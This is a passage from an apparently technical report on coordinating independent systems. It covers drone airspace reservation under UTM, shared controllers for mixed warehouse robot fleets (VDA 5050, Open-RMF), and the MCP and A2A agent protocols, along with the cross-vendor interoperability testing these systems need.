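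The European Commission (2025) lets operators of large turbine-powered aeroplanes choose between TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa, the ACAS X version for these aircraft. An aircraft with the older system can therefore meet one whose newer system would have chosen a different manoeuvre. The two remain compatible because each accepts the other's message about which vertical direction to avoid. This is a more useful precedent for learned agents than four makers using identical logic, although ACAS X only has to choose among a few vertical manoeuvres.

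### Reserving blocks of air

Delivery drones usually fly below 400 feet (about 120 metres), beyond their operators' sight and without an air traffic controller. Under *uncrewed traffic management* (UTM), each operator uses a *service supplier*, a company or in-house system that plans flights to avoid overlapping with other operators' flights. This planning is called *strategic deconfliction*. The suppliers follow a common standard, ASTM International's F3548-21.

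*UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) describes the procedure. Before a flight, the supplier divides the route into a series of blocks, each covering an area, a range of heights and a period of time. It then asks a shared *discovery service* which other flights are planned nearby. The discovery service keeps only references to flights, so the supplier requests the full details from the suppliers that hold them. If its blocks don't overlap those of any other flight, the supplier registers the new flight with the discovery service.

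Each registered flight has a version number that changes when its plan changes. When a supplier submits its own plan, it has to include the current version numbers of nearby flights to prove it has seen their latest plans. If a rival has registered or changed a nearby flight in the meantime, the discovery service refuses the plan and the supplier has to check again.

### Two deliveries over one junction

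Suppose that at 11:40 operator A plans a delivery. One block of its route covers the air 60 to 90 metres above a road junction between 12:04 and 12:06. A's supplier finds no other flight there and registers the plan. At 11:50 a customer orders lunch from operator B, whose drone would cross the same junction at 70 to 100 metres between 12:05 and 12:07.

B's supplier learns of A's flight through the discovery service and compares the two blocks. They overlap from 70 to 90 metres between 12:05 and 12:06. A registered first, so B has to change its plan. B can leave a minute later and enter the junction at 12:06, fly between 90 and 120 metres, or go around the junction. A can keep its plan even if its parcel could easily have waited and B is delivering a hot lunch.

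Planning first protects A only while A keeps to its plan. Suppose B chose to leave a minute later and reserved the junction from 12:06 to 12:08. If A's drone then leaves three minutes late, it needs the junction from 12:07 to 12:09, so A has to plan around B's reservation. A could guard against this by reserving the junction from 12:00 to 12:30, but B would then have to wait 25 minutes or take another route. If nothing limits the size of a reservation, an operator gains by reserving more than it needs.

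### When many plans arrive at once

An operator counts as first if its plan is registered first, even if another operator asked earlier. If A and B submit plans within a second of each other, both suppliers may check the same information about the airspace. If B's supplier finishes first, A's version numbers are out of date and A has to start again, even though A's customer may have ordered first.

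Each registration invalidates the checks in progress for nearby flights, so successful registrations in the same area are separated by at least the time one check takes, however many computers the suppliers use. If a check takes 0.75 seconds, 40 flights in the same area need at least 30 seconds to register.

Jessen simulated such a rush at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A sudden airspace restriction forced two suppliers to replan 40 flights, while a drone already in the air had fallen behind its plan and had 60 seconds to register a new one before it had to declare an emergency procedure. When the 40 plans arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds, leaving about half the drone's time to calculate a new route and send it to the drone. Jessen concludes that the system needs a way to coordinate or prioritise plans, so that a drone in flight doesn't compete equally with drones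 on the ground.

The exact delay depends on the laboratory's own software, running on one computer, and on a scenario that Jessen calls hypothetical. The procedure itself causes the retries, so with faster software the problem would still appear, but at a higher load.

In a second test, the system always rejected one supplier's flight when both suppliers' connections to the discovery service were equally fast, but accepted it more often when the other supplier's connection was slower. A supplier can therefore gain airspace for its customers by moving its computers closer to the discovery service, much as high-frequency traders gain by being near an exchange.

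### Fairness and central control

First come, first served is simple, but it favours operators that know their schedules early. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that some people consider it fair because everyone has the same chance to be first, while others object that it disadvantages operators that can't plan far ahead. A company restocking pharmacies can register flights the day before, but one delivering hot meals cannot. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites research in which fleets faced unequal delays depending on when they filed their flight plans.

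An auction would let B pay for the junction if its lunch delivery were more urgent. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* reports the objection that richer operators would get the best routes, and leaves the choice of a fairness standard to the regulator. *FairFly* (2020) offers three definitions of fairness, one of which gives priority to privileged operators. It warns that smaller operators may stay out of the market if there is no explicit rule.

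A central planner that knew every operator's needs could move A by a minute and let B through. A company that runs a warehouse can put one controller over all its robots, but competing drone operators would have to give their plans, and the power to change them, to a body they all trusted. The federated system lets each operator keep its own supplier, but *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) points out that this system relies on suppliers behaving correctly. The version numbers show that a supplier had the current plans, but not that it compared them properly. The paper proposes a shared record that participants could verify.

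Suppliers are less likely to implement the discovery service differently if they use the same software. *A Systematic Security Testing Approach for InterUSS-based environments* (2026) describes InterUSS, an open-source version of the service maintained by the Linux Foundation. But whoever runs a local system must also add other components, which can create security holes if they are implemented poorly.

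### Live use in Texas and Europe

The FAA (2024) first allowed several commercial drone operators to share airspace in this way in July 2024, when it authorised Zipline and Alphabet's Wing to deliver packages in the Dallas area. Dallas Innovates quotes an FAA manager who said this was the first time the agency had recognised a third party to manage interactions between drones. Flytrex and Wing began using the method for daily deliveries near Dallas in May 2025.

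Flytrex and Wing reported flying about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026 (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*). Both companies had drones in the air at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. They reported no airspace conflicts and said the system had kept all planned flights apart. By January the wider FAA programme included 17 suppliers and operators.

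These figures come from the companies themselves. Because the discovery service is meant to reject overlapping plans, a perfect record of planned separation mainly shows that the procedure works as intended. It doesn't show how often a drone strayed from its block, or how many plans the suppliers had to change. Zero events in 8,000 flights is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. Traffic was also light, at about 260 flights a day if they all took place on the 31 active days, compared with the 40 plans in half a minute that caused trouble in Jessen's simulation.

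The European Union's equivalent is U-space, which InterUSS also supports. *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) describes how a flight authorisation service checks plans for conflicts, generally before take-off. During the flight, alerts and onboard collision avoidance handle any remaining conflicts. The EU regulation gives priority to special operations such as police and rescue flights, and handles requests of equal priority in order of arrival. Few counts of flights by competing operators in U-space appear to have been published, so the evidence from regular commercial use comes mostly from Texas.

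### The American rule

US operators still need individual approvals to fly routinely beyond visual line of sight. A proposed rule known as Part 108 would replace these approvals with general requirements. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and by law had 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026), the Transportation Department's chief of staff said the final rule would be very close to the proposal.

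The proposal would turn service suppliers into a regulated category, *automated data service providers*. According to an FAA fact sheet, the agency would approve and regulate them, and their services would have to meet industry standards after vetting and testing. An operator could act as its own provider or hire one. Operators can currently choose whether to take part in strategic deconfliction, but TTP's *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, a consultancy's reading of the proposal, says they would have to take part, and monitor whether their drones keep to their plans, to fly routinely in controlled airspace or over more densely populated areas.

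The evidence behind this requirement is in dispute. Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM* reports doubts about whether the FAA has enough assurance that the flights it approves are safe. Wing's Reinaldo Negron responds in the same article that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory independently validated the safety case for strategic deconfliction. This validation is stronger evidence than the operators' own flight counts, but it covers only flights that take part in the system.

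### Aircraft outside the system

The discovery service can only keep apart flights that someone has registered. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, notes that drones flown for recreation or under the existing rules for small commercial drones would remain outside Part 108. A hobbyist's drone could therefore be in B's reserved block without B's supplier knowing, and so could a helicopter or a crop-spraying plane. Drones under Part 108 would need equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft, but this equipment works best with aircraft that broadcast their position.

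The FAA's proposed rule would make drones yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. Drones would have to yield to other crewed aircraft only near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) says many of the provisions severely endanger crewed aircraft at low altitude. Ray's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) reports that many commenters expected confusion from rules that vary by location. The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026 to gather more input on this issue.

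A pilot near the edge of a town may not know whether the area below is dense enough to give a non-broadcasting aircraft priority. If the pilot thinks it is but the drone's software classifies it as too sparse, each will expect the other to yield. Two ships run the same risk when it is unclear whether one is crossing the other's path or overtaking it. Carrying a transmitter removes the doubt, because the drone must then yield everywhere, but it puts the cost of preventing the misunderstanding on pilots who were flying there before the drones arrived.

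## A common interface for mobile robots of different makes

A warehouse owner decides which robots may enter, whereas the pilot of a crop-spraying plane can stay outside the drone operators' system. The owner can therefore require driverless forklifts, tugs and carts of every make to obey one controller, if they and the controller use the same messages. Some of these robots recognise obstacles with trained software, but engineers write the rules for sharing the floor.

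Each maker usually supplies its own *fleet controller*, a program that assigns jobs and plans routes. MiR, a robot maker, acknowledges that robots of different brands often can't work under the same controller. On a site with two makes, each controller plans only for its own fleet. If a forklift of one make enters a narrow aisle from the west while a tug of another make enters from the east, each robot detects an obstacle and stops, and each controller waits for the obstacle to move. The same thing happens at a lift when a robot inside can't get out because a robot of another make is waiting at the door to get in.

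According to *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets* (O'Shei, 2026), sites with robots of different makes have usually given each make its own part of the floor or paid an integrator to connect the makers' software. Dividing the floor doesn't help where every robot needs the same lift.

### Orders in VDA 5050

VDA 5050 is a free, voluntary specification of the messages between one central controller and robots of any make. The German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA publish it. The current version, 3.0.0, is dated March 2026, and VDA (2026) announced its release on 20 April after seven years of development.

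VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) describes how a fleet controller gives orders to robots. The controller keeps a map of the site in which *nodes* are points on the floor and *edges* are the stretches between them. An order is a chain of nodes and edges for one robot, and the controller marks each of them as released or not. The released part comes first and is called the *base*, which the robot is allowed to drive. The rest is the *horizon*, the route the controller has planned but not yet permitted. The robot must stop at the last node of the base unless the controller extends the base in time.

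The controller can change the horizon at any time, but it can't take back the base. Wireless messages may arrive late or not at all, so the controller has to assume that the robot has already driven the whole base. A cancel command exists, but it can be delayed or lost in the same way. Each update to an order begins with the last node of the old base, so a robot that has missed an update can detect that the next one doesn't connect to its route and reject it.

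Robots reply with state messages that list the last node passed, the nodes and edges still ahead, and any errors. A robot sends one whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. Errors have four levels of severity. A robot with a dirty scanner sends a warning and carries on, while one that has lost track of its position must stop until a person helps.

### Two robots and one aisle

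Suppose one VDA 5050 controller now directs both the forklift and the tug. The aisle runs from node B in the west to node C in the east. The forklift has to travel from A, west of the aisle, to D, east of it. The tug has to travel from F, in the east, to A. Node E is a bay beside C, off the forklift's route.

| Step | Controller | Forklift | Tug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases A–B–C–D to the forklift. Releases F–E to the tug and previews E–C–B–A | Enters the aisle | Drives to E |
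| 2 | Sends nothing | Drives through the aisle | Stops at E, the end of its base |
| 3 | Receives the forklift's report that it has passed D | Is clear of the aisle | Waits at E |
| 4 | Releases E–C–B–A to the tug | Drives on | Enters the aisle |

The tug waits for the forklift, but the forklift does not wait for any robot, so the wait-for graph described in Section 3 contains no loop. Withholding the edge between B and C from the tug is enough to prevent a loop, and neither robot needs information about the other.

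The controller has to release D along with the aisle. If it released the forklift's route only as far as C while another robot stood at D waiting to go west, the forklift would block the aisle that the other robot needed. The same principle applies at a box junction, which drivers may enter only when their exit is clear.

Lost messages delay the robots here but don't cause a collision. If the controller misses the forklift's report from D, the tug waits longer, but the next report arrives within 30 seconds. If the tug misses its update, it stays at E, and its state messages still show the old update number, so the controller can send the order again.

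VDA 5050 does not require the controller to make these choices. VDA lists resolving deadlocks among the controller's tasks but leaves the method, along with routing and priorities, outside the specification. If the map also had a node M halfway along the aisle, a poorly designed controller could release the route as far as M to both robots. They would meet there even though every message complied with VDA 5050.

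Each robot also decides for itself when it has passed a node, as long as its reference point is within a permitted distance of the node and it faces roughly the right way. One make might report D as soon as it is within that distance, and another only when it reaches the node's centre. If the permitted distance is 0.5 metres and the forklift's load extends 2 metres behind its reference point, D must lie at least 2.5 metres beyond the aisle. Otherwise the controller may send the tug in while the load is still in the way.

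### Robots that plan their own paths

A robot that can steer around a pallet can make little use of that ability if its order fixes its exact track. VDA's *Mobile robots for internal material transport* (2024) announced version 2.1.0, which introduced *corridors*, strips on either side of the track within which a robot may avoid obstacles. Version 3.0 lets robots choose their own paths between nodes, while the controller sets rules for areas of the floor called *zones*. Some zones are closed, some have a speed limit or a direction of travel, and some require permission to enter. The robots also send the controller their planned paths, with estimated arrival times at nearby points.

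The owner could make the aisle a *release zone*, which robots may enter only with permission. The forklift requests access in its state message, and the controller grants it, perhaps until a set time. If the tug then requests access, the controller queues the request. If the controller withdraws a permission, it must treat the permission as still valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal, so a lost message can't put two robots in the zone.

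The owner also chooses whether a robot stops, continues or leaves by an evacuation manoeuvre if its permission runs out while it is inside. If the owner chooses nothing, the robot stops and reports an error. This default would work poorly in a narrow aisle, because a robot whose permission was renewed late would block it.

Robots don't have to support every type of zone, and some support none. Each robot sends the controller a factsheet that lists the zone types it can process. A forklift that supports release zones and a tug that doesn't can still share the aisle, but the controller has to manage the tug by withholding edges. A site owner who reads only "supports VDA 5050" in two brochures won't know whether the robots support any of the same zone types.

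### Sharing positions without giving orders

MassRobotics, a Massachusetts non-profit, took a less demanding approach with a group of robot and software companies. Its standard lets robots of different makes broadcast their positions and other basic information in one format. ABI Research's *MassRobotics’ Push for Interoperability Preempts Major Growth in AMRs* reports that the group left out harder matters such as assigning tasks. Kap Choi of the robot navigation company BlueBotics says the group kept the standard simple so that every company could adopt it. Site owners can use the data to build a dashboard that shows all their robots, according to The Robot Report.

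In the aisle, the standard would give each maker's controller the other robot's position, but no rule for which robot should go first. If one controller gives way to the robot nearer the aisle and the other gives way to the robot with the heavier load, both may wait or both may go. The position data does help a fleet that can plan around a robot it doesn't control. In 2022 MassRobotics and its partners were working on a second version, which would let fleets share their missions to keep too many robots from taking the same route at once.

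### Negotiating over a shared schedule

The Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) documents Open-RMF, open-source software that leaves each maker's controller in charge of its own robots. According to OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, every fleet reports its robots' planned routes and timing to a shared schedule. When two plans conflict, each fleet's controller proposes its preferred route and alternatives that would accommodate the other fleet. The *judge*, a program that the site's integrator installs, then picks a combination of the proposed routes.

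Suppose the forklift is due in the aisle from second 0 to second 40, and the tug from second 10 to second 50. If the forklift goes first, the tug enters 30 seconds late. If the tug goes first, the forklift enters 50 seconds late. The standard judge minimises the total delay, so it sends the forklift first. A site could replace that judge with one that gives urgent jobs priority. The drone operators' system in Section 8 would give the space to whichever operator registered first.

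This works only if the fleets let Open-RMF influence their robots. OSRF distinguishes four levels of access. With full control, Open-RMF can direct each robot's path. With "traffic light" access, it can only pause and resume robots. With "read only" access, it can see their positions but can't affect them. A fleet with no connection can't take part, and OSRF expects deadlocks if it shares the floor. A shared space can hold at most one read-only fleet, because other fleets can plan around it, but two read-only fleets can't change their plans to avoid each other.

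Negotiations can also fail, especially when many robots are moving at once. OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, parts of which date from 2020, accepts that the robots may then deadlock, but argues that a solution is practically certain once they stand still, because their positions no longer change during the calculation. That seems too confident. A solution exists only if some robot can still move out of the way, and the Zoox in Austin was standing still with no room left behind it. The FAQ also notes that many robots can't change their routes on the fly.

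The developers later added locks for tight spots. ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF* shows one that covers a cluster of lanes around a place where robots pick up and drop off carts. While one robot holds the lock, all others must wait outside the cluster, even if negotiation would let them in. The lock works like a release zone, and its addition suggests that negotiation alone was not dependable enough in tight spots.

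The two designs can be combined. In *Vda5050*, a 2021 thread on the developers' forum, a developer proposed an adapter that would act as the central controller for a group of VDA 5050 robots and represent them in Open-RMF.

### What trials have shown

On 10 April 2024, eight robots from different manufacturers carried goods around a 500-square-metre test field in Dortmund under one VDA 5050 controller. Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* (2024) reports that they avoided collisions and moved smoothly without human intervention. The trial shows that one controller can command robots of several makes, but it is a weak test of how a mixed fleet would work in narrow aisles over months of ordinary use, because it was a public demonstration with more than 60 square metres of floor per robot. In 2022 the software company InOrbit demonstrated both VDA 5050 and the MassRobotics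 standard, according to Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics, Partners Demonstrate Interoperability Standard at AMR and Logistics Week*. Published measurements from working sites, such as blockages per week before and after a change of system, appear scarce.

Release notes for a VDA 5050 software library, on a site run by the Open Logistics Foundation, list two repaired faults that show how products can depart from the specification. In one, the software treated a replacement order as an extension of the old one. In the other, an order's horizon could remain after the order was cancelled. Either fault could give a robot a different route from the one its controller has on record, which is dangerous when the controller uses that record to keep an aisle clear.

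Manufacturers also implement VDA 5050 differently. MiR, for example, supports it through a separate adapter that connects its robots to other companies' controllers. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the KIT institute that leads technical work on the standard, urges users to stop thinking of robots and their controller as an inseparable unit. However, someone still has to set up each type of robot to work with the controller.

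VDA leaves out safety requirements, cybersecurity, acceptance tests and the connection to lifts and doors, so the owner, the integrator and the makers must settle much of this in their own contracts. VDA doesn't assign responsibility either. If the forklift and the tug block an aisle, the contracts determine whether the robot makers, the controller's supplier or the integrator has to fix it.

### When the controller fails

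If the central controller fails, robots of every make can stop at once. A VDA 5050 robot that loses its connection drives to the end of its base, the released part of its route, and stops there. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot with a 30-metre base keeps driving for 20 seconds. A 150-metre base would keep it going for 100 seconds, but the controller would have to keep all 150 metres free of conflicting traffic and couldn't revoke the release. If bases never end inside an aisle, the stopped robots at least leave the aisles passable.

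Open-RMF spreads the computing across the fleets, but its schedule is still a central database. In 2022 the developers added a way to keep the schedule running if its machine fails, according to the *rmf_traffic_msgs* change log on ROS Index.

### What makers are willing to open up

According to OSRF, robot makers tend to resist sharing computers with rivals because they are often responsible for keeping their own systems running, and this shaped Open-RMF's design. In *API to integrate a fleet manager*, an integrator posting as Cavalletta98 understood that Open-RMF could not fully control one maker's fleet and asked how to connect it at a lower level. Cavalletta98 doesn't explain why full control was not possible, and the reason could be technical or commercial.

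There is now also an international standard, ISO 21423. Work on it began in July 2023, followed by a draft in July 2025 and a final draft in May 2026, according to *Robotics*, the project record of the German standards body DIN. O'Shei had reported its publication by 4 November 2026. He writes that it covers coordination between robots, connections to doors and lifts, and links to a company's other software, with a common format for robots to report their position, speed and condition.

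O'Shei objects that a shared format doesn't determine which robot yields when the floor is busy. He describes ISO 21423 as closer to the MassRobotics standard than to VDA 5050, although it covers lifts, which VDA 5050 does not. He also expects that some makers may use it only to export data while their own closed software controls traffic. Such a maker could advertise support for the standard and still refuse commands from any other company's controller, so a buyer who wants one controller for the whole site has to ask separately whether the robots will accept its commands.

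## Agent protocols and cross-vendor testing

A warehouse robot that supports VDA 5050 can follow an order from another company's controller, but the standard doesn't specify which robot enters an aisle first. Language-model agents from different firms now have common message formats too, but these leave a similar gap. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data such as a calendar or a database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Because the agents that use these protocols are learned, two of them can act on different assumptions even when a message arrives intact.

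### Calling a tool

In MCP, the program that runs the agent is the *client*, and the program that offers tools is the *server*. The client fetches a list of tools, each with the arguments it accepts, and calls one by name. Earlier versions opened with a handshake and maintained a session. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the version of 28 July 2026 dropped both, so that any copy of a server can answer any request. Each request now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and the optional features the client supports. The client can first send a discovery request to get the server's features.

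When a tool needs something the client has not supplied, such as the user's approval of a cost, the server replies with a list of questions, and the client resends the original call with the answers. If the first call already took effect, resending it could, for example, make a payment twice. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, a company newsletter, quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that protection against this "is not directly enforced by MCP". The server's developer therefore has to build it.

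Authentication relies on existing web login standards. The July version requires clients to check which login service issued an authorisation before using it, and no longer allows them to reuse one service's credentials with another.

### Handing over a task

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the current version of A2A, whose text the maintainers froze on 12 March 2026. The protocol is designed for agents that cannot see each other's models, tools, memory or plans. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a file at a fixed place on its owner's website that lists its skills, endpoints and accepted login methods. The endpoints appear in order of preference, each with a message format and a protocol version, and the client uses the first one it supports.

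The client then sends a message made up of text, files or structured data. The agent either replies directly or opens a *task*, a record with an identifier, a current state and any results. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines nine states:

| State | Meaning | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The agent has accepted the task or is carrying it out | Wait, or ask to cancel |
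| Input required, authorisation required | The agent needs information or permission | Supply it or refuse |
| Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | The task has ended | Start a new task, because the old one takes no more messages |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Ask again |

The agent's owner can sign the card so that clients can detect an altered copy. As Ghumare points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the client should trust the organisation that signed the card. Moving a task to "authorisation required" doesn't grant permission. The credentials should travel by a separate channel so that other agents in a chain can't read them.

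### Two firms and one lorry

Suppose a furniture retailer's agent hires a haulier through the haulier's own agent. The two firms built their agents separately, on different models.

| Step | Retailer's agent | Haulier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds "pallet delivery" on the haulier's card and asks for 12 pallets to go from Leeds to its Bristol shop by Friday | Opens a task and plans to arrive at 9:00 on Friday |
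| 2 | Reports that another supplier has the loading bay at 9:00 and that the bay is free at 11:00 | Receives the report |
| 3 | Moves the other supplier to 11:00 | Moves its lorry to 11:00 |
| 4 | Loses its connection | Reports that the lorry has broken down and the pallets are at a depot in Derby |
| 5 | Reconnects and sees that the task has failed because no other lorry is free | Has marked the task as failed |
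| 6 | Hires a second haulier to collect 12 pallets from Leeds | Keeps the pallets in Derby |

Every message here could comply with A2A, yet the two sides understood "by Friday" differently. The retailer needed the goods before the shop opened on Friday, while the haulier's agent took the deadline to include Friday itself. A structured date field would have helped only if its definition also fixed the hour. The skill on the agent's card is also open to interpretation, because A2A describes skills only by names, descriptions, tags and examples. Ghumare notes that matching a task to an agent still depends on a model's judgement or the client's own rule.

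Both agents gave way in the third step, so the lorry and the other supplier would have arrived together at 11:00. If both agents then moved their bookings back, the two arrivals would clash at 9:00 again. A tie-break rule, such as moving the later booking, would settle this, but A2A doesn't contain one. General written advice to avoid arbitrary choices, like that tested in Section 2, doesn't help when one party has to move.

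The breakdown exposes a third gap. The A2A Protocol warns that a client may miss status messages while disconnected, and that messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information. The "failed" status shows that the task is over, but not where the pallets are or who must bring them back. To find out, the retailer's agent has to open a new task that refers to the old one. Cancelling the task might not have stopped the first haulier either, since an agent only has to attempt a cancellation. And if the retailer's agent had sent its first request twice because no reply came, two lorries might have set off, because the haulier's agent can use the message's identifier to spot a duplicate but doesn't have to.

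Firms can close such gaps with *extensions*, optional additions that an agent lists on its card. A freight extension could define deadlines to the minute, specify that the later booking must move and require a report on the goods after a failure. An agent can also make an extension compulsory, but it must then refuse clients that don't support it, so each compulsory extension reduces the number of agents it can work with.

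### Failures inside one system

Most published evidence on failed teamwork between language-model agents comes from teams that a single developer assembled. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 studies, including one by Cemri and co-authors (2025). Cemri's group read records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Misalignment includes one agent ignoring what another has told it, or going ahead without asking for a missing detail.

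All these failures arose inside single systems, where one team wrote every agent's instructions. The study therefore doesn't measure how often agents from different firms fail when they work together. It does suggest that agents can misunderstand each other even when they share a developer, so a failed handover between firms may not be due to their different conventions. Before testing across vendors, a firm should measure how often its agent fails at the same job when paired with a copy of itself.

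### Free text or fixed fields

Language-model agents can handle a situation nobody planned for, such as a shop that closes early for a funeral, by describing it in a sentence. This advantage over older software weakens the case for responding to the lorry example by replacing free text with fixed fields for everything that matters. A standard with a field for every such case would take years to write, and both firms would have to update for each new field.

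Fixed formats also cause errors. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test of calling several functions at once, in which models in a dedicated structured mode averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls, against 21 for models that received the instructions as ordinary text. Another study they review found that models tend to invent a plausible value when a user leaves out something a tool requires. A free-text request leaves such an omission visible, but if a freight form has a compulsory field for the delivery hour, an agent that doesn't know the hour may fill in 17:00, and the other side cannot tell this guess from a real deadline.

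But free text is hard to test, because no program can reliably check whether two agents understand a sentence the same way. The maze experiments in Section 2 support combining free text with fixed fields, since pairs that agreed on a notation first did better. For the lorry, the firms could use fixed fields for the time, the number of pallets and their current location, allow "unknown" as a value, and leave the rest to text. A2A permits this, since one message can hold both text and structured data.

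### Why passing alone is not enough

A *conformance test* checks one product against the text of a standard. An *interoperability test* checks whether two or more products work together. A product can pass a conformance test and fail an interoperability test when the standard is ambiguous, offers options or omits something that matters.

The A2A specification, at least in the copy that a contributor hosts, is ambiguous about when an agent should respond to a message. The section on sending messages requires the agent to return a task or a reply immediately. A later section on settings requires it, by default, to wait until the task ends or needs input. Suppose one firm follows the first section and programs its client to give up after 30 seconds, while another follows the second and builds an agent that answers after 20 minutes. Each firm has followed part of the specification, but their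 products cannot complete a long task together. Ghumare treats waiting as the correct default and suspects that it causes many of the timeouts developers complain about.

Optional parts of a protocol cause a simpler failure. A2A lets an agent offer only one of its three message formats, so a client that supports only another can't connect, even though both products comply. Similarly, a client on version 0.3 gets an error when it calls an agent that offers only 1.0. These problems are easy to notice because the request fails, whereas the misreading of "by Friday" produced a task that looked normal until the lorry arrived.

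Two products can work together because both use the same faulty library, and then fail to work with a third that follows the protocol specification.

A2A and MCP both now have test kits. For A2A, Ghumare lists a web tool that shows an agent's raw messages beside a validation report, a kit that tests the project's own software libraries against one another, and samples that test a new server with both new and old clients. MCP's maintainers score their libraries by the share of conformance tests they pass, and Model Context Protocol reports 100 per cent for the Ruby library. These kits test the code that sends and receives messages, so an agent could pass all of them and still miscoordinate with another agent, for example by sending a lorry to the wrong slot.

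New protocol versions can also break compatibility between existing programs. A2A 1.0 broke every program written to read version 0.3, and the JavaScript library was not ready until 22 July 2026, four months after the text froze. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show that the company's product for linking business software moved to 1.0 in August, also with a breaking change. MCP's maintainers have announced two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. According to their schedule in Model Context Protocol, test versions of the main libraries will appear about six weeks before each release, and the last month will be limited to critical security fixes and repairs to defects serious enough to block the release. Developers will therefore have a short period to test their clients and servers together while the text can still change.

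### The number of pairs

Among *n* products, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs can meet, which is 45 pairs for 10 products and 1,225 for 50. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. If each had one product, those products would form at least 11,175 pairs.

These counts are too low for agents. Either agent in a pair can hand over the work, so 50 products give 2,450 combinations of client and server. Some jobs also need three agents, as when the loading bay has its own, and 50 products form 19,600 groups of three. When one of the 50 products changes, 49 pairs need testing again.

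Conformance testing requires far fewer tests than testing every pair of products, since 50 products need only 50 conformance tests. It makes sense to run these tests first because they are few and they remove products that would fail with every other product.

### Bringing competitors into one room

For decades, engineers have handled the large number of product pairs that need testing by meeting to test them together. Sun Microsystems, which developed the Network File System, a protocol for using files stored on another computer, started the Connectathon events in the 1980s. Engineers from competing companies brought their machines, often with unreleased software, connected them to one network and tested clients against servers. When a pair failed, the two engineers could read the messages together and often fix the code the same day. Companies kept the results confidential, which made it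 safe to bring unfinished products but left few public counts of the faults they found.

Health care adopted the method in the late 1990s through Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative of clinicians and suppliers. IHE first narrows broad standards to one job, such as sending an X-ray order to the imaging department. At its Connectathons, a product typically has to complete each test with three partners from other companies, while monitors check the records. For 50 products that can all partner one another, this takes at least 75 tests, or about 6 per cent of the 1,225 possible pairs. The other pairs go untested on the assumption that a product that works with three partners will work with the rest.

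The European standards body ETSI runs similar events, called Plugtests, for technologies including telecoms equipment and radio links between vehicles. It also uses them to find unclear passages and report these to the committee that wrote the standard. Within an hour, a Plugtest would probably have caught the two A2A passages on waiting. Pass rates from these events need careful interpretation because they cover only the tests that participants ran, often after on-the-spot repairs.

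The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, uses cross-vendor testing to check the specifications themselves. Its 1996 rules required at least two independent, interoperable implementations of every feature before a specification could reach the second of three stages, and features that couldn't be shown to work this way had to be removed. Since 2011 there have been two stages, and the final one still requires two independent implementations that work together, along with wide use. Meeting the rule shows that two teams could build compatible products from the same document, but the rule doesn't cover how owners configure them. The routing protocol BGP met the rule for the second stage in 2006, yet networks that use it can still switch routes forever, as the ring of three in Section 6 does.

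### Testing agents that vary

Unlike a file server, which responds to the same request in the same way until someone changes its code, a language-model agent may answer differently on each run, so one successful handover shows only that success is possible. As with the drone flights in Section 8, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a pair fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Testing all 1,225 pairs of 50 products would take about 3.7 million runs, and each update to one product would take 147,000 more to retest its 49 pairs.

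Those numbers are manageable for software that can test itself overnight. At an assumed cost of 10 cents a run, the retest after an update would cost $14,700, a small expense for an agent that books freight or trades but a large one for an agent that arranges lunches. Choosing which situations to test is harder. Three thousand uneventful deliveries would not show how agents handle breakdowns, so the tests have to deliberately include lost messages, double bookings and failed plans.

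Many products share an underlying model, which might reduce the amount of testing needed. If 50 products use five models between them, there are only 15 combinations of models, counting each with itself. But each firm adds its own instructions and tools, and in the Cat and Dog game, programs that one model wrote in separate runs sometimes clashed. Results for a pair of models can therefore help testers decide which products to test first, but they can't replace testing the products themselves.

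The way engineers fix failures at a Connectathon also transfers poorly to learned agents. An engineer there changes a line of code and reruns the test, but changing a learned agent's instructions or training it further can alter how it behaves with partners it has already passed tests with. A firm can limit this by staying on a fixed version of the model and repeating the tests before switching to another.

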